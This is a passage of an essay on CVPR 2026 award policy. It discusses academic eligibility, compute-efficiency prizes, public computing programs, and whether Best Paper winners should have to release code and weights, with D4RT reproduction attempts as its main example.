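SAM 3D shows how awkward these rules become when people have two jobs. The version CVPR published lists Meta Superintelligence Labs as the only affiliation for all 22 authors. But Georgia Gkioxari, one of the four project leads, is also an assistant professor at Caltech, and Ziqi Ma, whom the paper lists as an intern, is one of her graduate students, according to Caltech's *Georgia Gkioxari Co-Leads Major 3D Perception Model Built on AI*. A third author, Jitendra Malik, is a longtime professor at UC Berkeley.

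In the Caltech interview, Gkioxari calls SAM 3D "a very personal project" that follows from her years of research on 3D. So Caltech presents the paper partly as its own professor's achievement, though the title page doesn't mention Caltech. NitroGen, by contrast, lists Gkioxari only under Caltech. It lists two other professors, Yejin Choi and Yuke Zhu, under both NVIDIA and a university.

If the organizers went by the title page, whether a paper by Gkioxari and Ma qualified would depend on which employer they chose to list. Excluding anyone who has a job at a company would close this loophole but hurt students, because Ma couldn't compete with any paper co-written with her adviser, even if they used only Caltech's computers. Depending on the wording, the rule might also exclude Matthias Niessner, one of the critics, because he co-founded Synthesia.

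A better rule would base eligibility on where the authors did the work and who paid for it. That would exclude SAM 3D but allow a project that the same professor and student did at Caltech with Caltech's money. The organizers would have to rely on authors to report this honestly, but they already do that for conflicts of interest.

### CVPR's awards for efficiency and transparency

CVPR 2026's three compute awards all avoided the question of who counts as an academic. CVPR set these criteria:

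| Award | What it recognizes |
|---|---|
| Efficient CVPR badge | Strong efficiency compared with papers on similar tasks |
| Compute Gold Star | Outstanding efficiency |
| Compute Transparency Champion | High-quality logs of training runs |

For efficiency, the committee could use measures such as the compute needed for each unit of improvement:

cost of improvement = compute used / (new score − best earlier score)

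Suppose one team uses 100 GPU-hours to raise a score by one point, and another uses 2,000 to raise it by ten. The first team used 100 GPU-hours per point and the second used 200, so the first looks twice as efficient, though most people would rather have the second team's method. Authors can also make their method look better by comparing it with a weak competitor. The committee could also use other criteria, which should help with both problems. But many of the figures it used were the authors' own estimates, based on data such as cloud bills or the number of GPUs multiplied by training time.

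At least three papers won the Compute Transparency Champion award. One was the paper on adding touch to 3D scenes, and another was TokenTrace, which traces the creative influences in AI-generated images. DECaDE (2026), a research center at the University of Surrey, says its researchers developed TokenTrace with Adobe Research, so company involvement didn't disqualify a paper. A third winning paper came from a team that included researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. PolyU's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026) describes the prize as the highest recognition in the reporting initiative. CVPR doesn't appear to have published a list of the papers that received the efficiency badge or the Gold Star.

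The compute awards got little attention. CVPR promised the winners special highlights at the conference and a featured place on its website, but didn't mention the awards in its press release on the best papers. A list of press releases from CVPR (2026) has headlines about robotics, the trade show and an art program, but none about efficiency or transparency. Most of the publicity seems to have come from the winners' own institutions.

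Efficient research also has its own workshop at CVPR. One paper in CVF's *Efficient Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2026) presents a fast method for finding anomalies in 3D scans. Workshop papers don't count as main conference papers, though, so they usually help a career less.

The simplest way for CVPR to reward good ideas that need little compute would be to announce one efficiency prize on the same stage as Best Paper. The prize would need a clear compute limit and a committee to check the winner's figures. Company teams could enter too, but they would have to stay within the same limit.

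### Contests with a compute limit

Some AI contests already work this way. In the LLM Efficiency Challenge at NeurIPS 2023, entrants had 24 hours on one GPU to adapt an open language model. The Low-Power Computer Vision Challenge, which began in 2015, instead rewards programs that run efficiently on small devices, so its results are little indication of how much compute went into training.

A contest can enforce a compute limit better than a paper prize can, because the organizers can rerun the winning entry on standard hardware. They still can't see how many experiments a team ran beforehand. A team with 100 GPUs could test 100 training recipes in a day and submit the best one, which would still need only one GPU to rerun.

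*NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025) reports that the contest's top entries had overfitted to public tests, doing well on those but less well on new tasks. This shows the risk of judging efficiency by a single score. Careful selection of training data turned out to be essential, and that is a skill a small lab can develop.

A more encouraging example is the NanoGPT speedrun, an informal online contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. It helped produce Muon, a training algorithm that the Chinese company Moonshot later adapted for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Research on a small budget can therefore produce ideas that work at a very large scale, though we can't tell from one success how often this happens.

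### Do prizes change what people work on?

There is some evidence that prizes draw more research to a topic, though it doesn't come from academic awards or compute-limited prizes at conferences. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) used data on more than 11,000 topics to compare those associated with a prize with similar topics that weren't. In the five to ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more new researchers than the similar topics. Growth was stronger when the prize was specific to one discipline, honored recent work or came with money.

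CVPR's prizes are specific to one field and honor recent work, so they might have a similar effect. But the study can't fully separate the effect of a prize from the judgment of the people who award it. If a committee is good at spotting topics that are about to grow, those topics will grow faster even if the prize has no effect.

The study is also about topics, and academic work can be on any topic. An academic award might go to a theorem one year and a 3D generator the next, so it wouldn't steer researchers in any particular direction. An efficiency prize would steer them toward using less compute, because every winner would show how to get good results that way. If the aim is to change what people work on, the efficiency prize is more likely to succeed.

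### Public computing for universities

Governments could also give universities more GPUs. CVPR suggested that data from its compute forms could inform public programs such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing and data. The National Science Foundation started NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024, with companies contributing some of the resources. In 2025, the foundation began looking for an organization to run a longer-term version.

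Europe has been building more of its own computing capacity. By the end of 2025, the EU had selected 19 "AI Factories", centers that offer supercomputing and support to researchers and companies, especially startups. In Britain, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips. In principle, a machine of that size could provide the chip-hours for D4RT's main training run in about half an hour, and the roughly estimated chip-hours for SAM 3D in less than a day.

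No single team gets the whole machine. Researchers have to apply for time and compete with other fields, and their turn may come after a paper deadline. Still, public computing could help hundreds of teams a year, while an academic award would honor one. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a professor with a second job at Meta counts as an academic, although each program must set its own eligibility rules.

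More GPUs wouldn't remove every advantage companies have. Gkioxari told Caltech that the biggest hurdle for SAM 3D was getting the data to train it, and free computing time wouldn't pay for annotators.

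## Should a best paper have to release its code and weights?

A best paper should probably have to release its code and weights, with exceptions for safety and privacy. CVPR could apply the rule after papers are accepted, which would avoid most of the problems with anonymous review. Public weights, the numbers a model learns in training, would let researchers test and extend winning models they couldn't afford to train. But the rule wouldn't do much to help universities in particular. In 2026, it would have excluded Google's D4RT but probably not Microsoft's winning paper.

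### The complaint and the motion

After D4RT won Best Paper, Paul-Edouard Sarlin, known for work on matching points between images, complained that it came with no code and no public interface for trying the model, that some of the training data was private, and that the paper gave too little detail.

The official code and weights still seem to be unreleased. *FastD4RT* (Bi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that they weren't public. Sarlin is also right about the data. Zhang and colleagues name 11 public datasets, but they also used internal ones that they don't name, and they don't say in what proportions they mixed them.

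The complaint about detail is only partly fair. The paper gives the learning rate, the number of training steps and the probability of blurring a training clip (0.4). But the formula for the loss, which training tries to minimize, has two terms for the model's confidence, and the paper explains only one. The other may be a typo. Bi and colleagues also found no instructions for following a point from one segment of a long video to the next, so they had to devise their own method. The original code would probably answer both questions in minutes.

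Andrea Tagliasacchi proposed turning the complaint into a motion to limit Best Paper to papers with public code and weights. Ani Kembhavi, who co-wrote one of the 2023 Best Papers while at the Allen Institute for AI, suggested requiring the training data too.

The motion would need more precise wording to work as a rule. "Code" could mean the program that runs a model or the one that trains it, and some papers have no weights to release. ChordEdit didn't train a model, and the 2019 Best Paper was about the geometry of light paths. A sensible version would require authors to release whatever their main results depend on.

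### What can others do with a release?

That depends on what the team releases:

| Release | Rerun the paper's tests | Try the model on new videos | Modify the model | Retrain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online interface only | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| Weights and the code to run them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training code only | After retraining | After retraining | After retraining | With other data |
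| Training code, weights and data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough chips |

If Google released D4RT's weights, outsiders could run the model on the same test videos and check whether it scores as well as the paper claims. To reproduce the result, they would also have to check that the published training method produces such a model, which would require training D4RT from scratch.

Training code therefore does little for a group that can't pay for the training. A university lab with eight GPUs could repeat D4RT's main training run, which took about 3,100 chip-hours, in 16 days if its GPUs were as fast as Google's chips. SAM 3D, at a rough estimate of 83,000 GPU-hours, would take the same GPUs 14 months. For SAM 3D the lab needs the weights, which it could start using the day it downloaded them.

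D4RT benefited from other people's weights, since its encoder started from those of VideoMAE, an earlier video model. When Zhang and colleagues started a smaller version from random weights, its depth error on the *Sintel* test rose from 0.302 to 0.738. They also removed unneeded parts of competing models to make a speed comparison fairer, which they couldn't have done through an online interface. Researchers outside Google can't do the same with the official D4RT.

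Under Kembhavi's proposal, others would also have the data, so they could repeat the training properly and check whether it included any test material. ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes, appears in both D4RT's training data and its tests. Researchers normally use separate scenes for each, and there is no sign that this team didn't, but outsiders can't check the internal datasets for overlap.

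Even a thorough release doesn't guarantee identical results. The code for *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation* (2026) covers every step from preparing the data to producing a contest entry, but differences in GPU behavior can change a rerun's results. The images and borrowed weights also keep their original licenses, some of which forbid commercial use.

Other releases don't work at all. *On the Reproducibility of Provenance-based Intrusion Detection that uses Deep Learning* describes an attempt to reproduce eight systems for detecting cyberattacks, all published at leading venues. The researchers found incomplete or broken code, missing datasets and unclear instructions. If CVPR adopted the motion, someone would have to run the finalists' code before the ceremony, because a link is little evidence that the code works.

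Having no code can be worse. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce machine learning papers, and one agent had to rebuild an image classifier from a paper without code. When the agent used the paper's printed rule for updating the weights, the classifier reached 11.8% accuracy in a short trial, barely better than guessing among ten categories. A standard method reached 83.3%. The paper may contain a mistake, or the agent may have misread it.

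### Has anyone managed to rebuild D4RT?

Several groups have built versions of D4RT, but the best-known one, Open-D4RT, doesn't match the published results. Jiaxin Li and a group called RHOS trained it and released the weights, so other teams have been able to test it.

The table shows errors in estimating depth, calculated as

error = average of |estimated depth − true depth| / true depth

An error of 0.148 means the estimates are off by about 15% on average, after the testers corrected each model's overall scale and offset.

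| Test videos | D4RT (Zhang and colleagues) | Open-D4RT (Bi and colleagues) | Open-D4RT (*MoGe-4D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel, animated film | 0.148 | 0.307 | 0.220 |
| ScanNet, indoor scenes | 0.018 | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| KITTI, driving | 0.051 | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Bonn, people moving indoors | 0.036 | 0.059 | 0.040 |

Open-D4RT does worse than the official D4RT on every test, and on ScanNet its error is about three times as high. The last two columns are both for Open-D4RT, but their results differ. *MoGe-4D* (2026), which presents another reconstruction model, reports a much lower error for Open-D4RT on *Sintel* than Bi and colleagues do. The teams may have prepared the videos differently or used different versions of the weights, so some of the gap with the official D4RT could come from the testing.

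Testing differences probably don't explain all of it. In *Gen4P*, Xia, Jiang and Zheng (2026) found that Open-D4RT's error on *Sintel* was 43% higher than that of VGGT, the 2025 Best Paper. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the official D4RT's error was 40% lower than VGGT's. Only a very unusual difference in procedure would reverse the ranking by that much.

The gap in tracking is larger but harder to interpret. On videos recorded with smart glasses, D4RT scored 24% on a measure that combines accuracy with detecting when a point is hidden. Open-D4RT scored 2.3% on videos of 300 frames, but 10.8% when Bi and colleagues used only the first 64 frames. Longer videos must be processed in more segments, and errors build up at each join. Video length therefore affects the score a lot, and the two teams may not have used the same length.

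None of this shows that Google's figures are wrong. Open-D4RT may have had worse data or less training, or its creators may have guessed a detail of the recipe wrong. Running the official weights through the same tests would show whether the published scores can be reproduced.

D4RT's speed is easier to check without the official weights, because it depends mainly on the network's design and the software. Bi and colleagues' faster program for Open-D4RT tracked 4,173 points through a video at 24 frames per second. Zhang and colleagues reported 1,570 on a different GPU. The original Open-D4RT program tracked 475, so good engineering matters too. Still, the claim that the design is fast looks sound.

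Other attempts have been more limited:

- A partial replication on GitHub uses VGGT's encoder and public data.
- PyPI's *d4rt* is a software package with code for the network's design. Its example builds a small, untrained version.
- *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning* (2026) used a version trained for 200,000 steps on eight public datasets, compared with 500,000 steps for the original. The aim was to test a new dataset, which improved the average tracking scores.

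Once Open-D4RT's weights were available, Bi and colleagues could examine how its decoder works. They found that its later layers draw on nearly the same small part of the scene data for every point. By skipping the rest and calculating fewer points, they made it two to six times faster without retraining. They can't tell whether the same shortcut would work on Google's model.

The lack of official weights may also hurt Google. *AdaPixFlow* (2026), a paper on predicting how objects move, uses Open-D4RT for all its D4RT results because no official version was available. Readers who skip the appendix could easily conclude that D4RT is worse than it is.

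### Beyer's objection

Lucas Beyer opposed the motion, arguing that landmark papers such as AlexNet and the Transformer came without code or weights. He helped invent the Vision Transformer, the type of network that D4RT uses as its encoder.

The record supports Beyer on weights but not on code. AlexNet was the 2012 image classifier that led most of the field to adopt deep learning. Its paper links to the team's GPU code for training such networks, but not to a trained model. Researchers at Berkeley later released weights for a close copy, and in 2025 the Computer History Museum and Google published the original source code. The 2017 Transformer paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models, links to its training and testing code but not to weights.

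Both papers would have failed the proposed test when they came out. But the motion is about prizes, and neither paper needed one to be published or read. Both appeared at NeurIPS without winning a best paper award, and this doesn't seem to have limited their influence.

A better version of Beyer's argument is that if the most important paper of the year can't win, the prize no longer goes to the best paper, and people may stop taking it seriously. This is a real drawback, and it would be hard to justify if authors had no control over whether they qualified, but they usually do. A team that wants the prize can release its model, but it can't easily change its members to pass a test of academic affiliation.

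Releasing weights is also much more common than in 2012. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, the 2016 Best Paper, released trained models months before the award, and VGGT's code and weights are public too. The rule would still have changed some results. Google's *Generative Image Dynamics*, one of the two Best Papers of 2024, doesn't appear to have an official code release.

Beyer is right that ideas can spread without code. D4RT is closed, but Xia and colleagues took its way of looking up points and combined it with Wan2.1, a public video generator. They trained their model on eight GPUs with public data, and its error on *Sintel* was 40% lower than Open-D4RT's. They used Open-D4RT for comparison even though one of the three authors belongs to the same Oxford group as D4RT's Andrew Zisserman. But they needed Wan2.1's openly released weights, which gave their model much of its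 ability.

The disagreement is partly about what the prize is for. If it honors an idea, a clear explanation should be enough. But CVPR's standard emphasizes impact on the field, including work that many people will use, and people can't use a model that hasn't been released.

### CVPR's rules, and others

CVPR encourages authors to release code but doesn't require it. Its advice for 2025 explicitly allows them to keep proprietary code private, and counts detailed pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps, as a code submission.

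CVPR is stricter about datasets. Under the 2025 advice, authors may train on private data, but they can't claim a dataset as a contribution unless they release it by the deadline for final versions. The motion would apply similar logic to prizes. Authors could still publish a paper about a private model, but it couldn't win Best Paper.

NeurIPS also doesn't require every paper to release code. Under its checklist, which *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) reproduces, reviewers can't reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution. Since 2025, the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, has expected authors to share their code and data by default and to justify any exceptions. These rules apply to publication, where a strict requirement could keep hundreds of teams from publishing a paper, while a rule for prizes would directly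 affect only a few teams.

### Anonymity, secrecy and safety

A public release during review would often reveal who wrote the paper. CVPR therefore lets authors attach anonymized code, with their names removed even from the license, and reviewers must later delete the code. Other authors wait to release their code. *Dynamic Latent Routing*, for example, withheld its code to stay anonymous and promised to release it on publication.

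A release requirement is easier to schedule for prizes. If the release were due when CVPR publishes the accepted papers, authors would have about three months after acceptance to tidy up their code. The organizers could ask every accepted team whether it planned to release, so that the question wouldn't reveal the shortlist. They could then check the finalists' links and drop any team that hadn't released what it promised.

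Companies may still refuse, because a model can be worth far more than a prize. Even a shortlisted team had only about a 7% chance of an honor in 2026. That chance might persuade an undecided team, but not one with a valuable product to protect. A research-only license would reduce the commercial risk. Patents are less of an obstacle, since CVPR already warns authors that publication counts as public disclosure, and they should plan their filings around that date.

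The award committee could test the model in private, which would show whether the scores were real and protect the company's secrets. But no one else could build on the model, so this would address only part of Sarlin's complaint.

Safety is a better reason for an exception. In its ethics guidelines, CVPR asks authors to consider whether their work could be used for surveillance or fraud, and suggests "gated release", meaning access only for approved users, as one way to limit harm. A rule requiring unrestricted weights would penalize authors for taking this advice. For datasets, CVPR already lets authors make people log in or ask permission, provided they don't unreasonably withhold or delay access, and the same wording would work for weights.

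Privacy is a bigger problem for Kembhavi's version, because a hospital can't publish its patients' scans to make a paper eligible. Weights are usually safer to share than the data behind them, but outsiders can sometimes work out whether a particular image was used in training. One of the 2026 award candidates was about how to do this.

Requiring the release of all training data could also exclude the teams the critics wanted to help. ChordEdit relies on a company's image generator, and ChordEdit's authors can't release data they never had. A more practical rule would require authors to publish the data they collected themselves, where the law and consent allow it, and to describe the rest.
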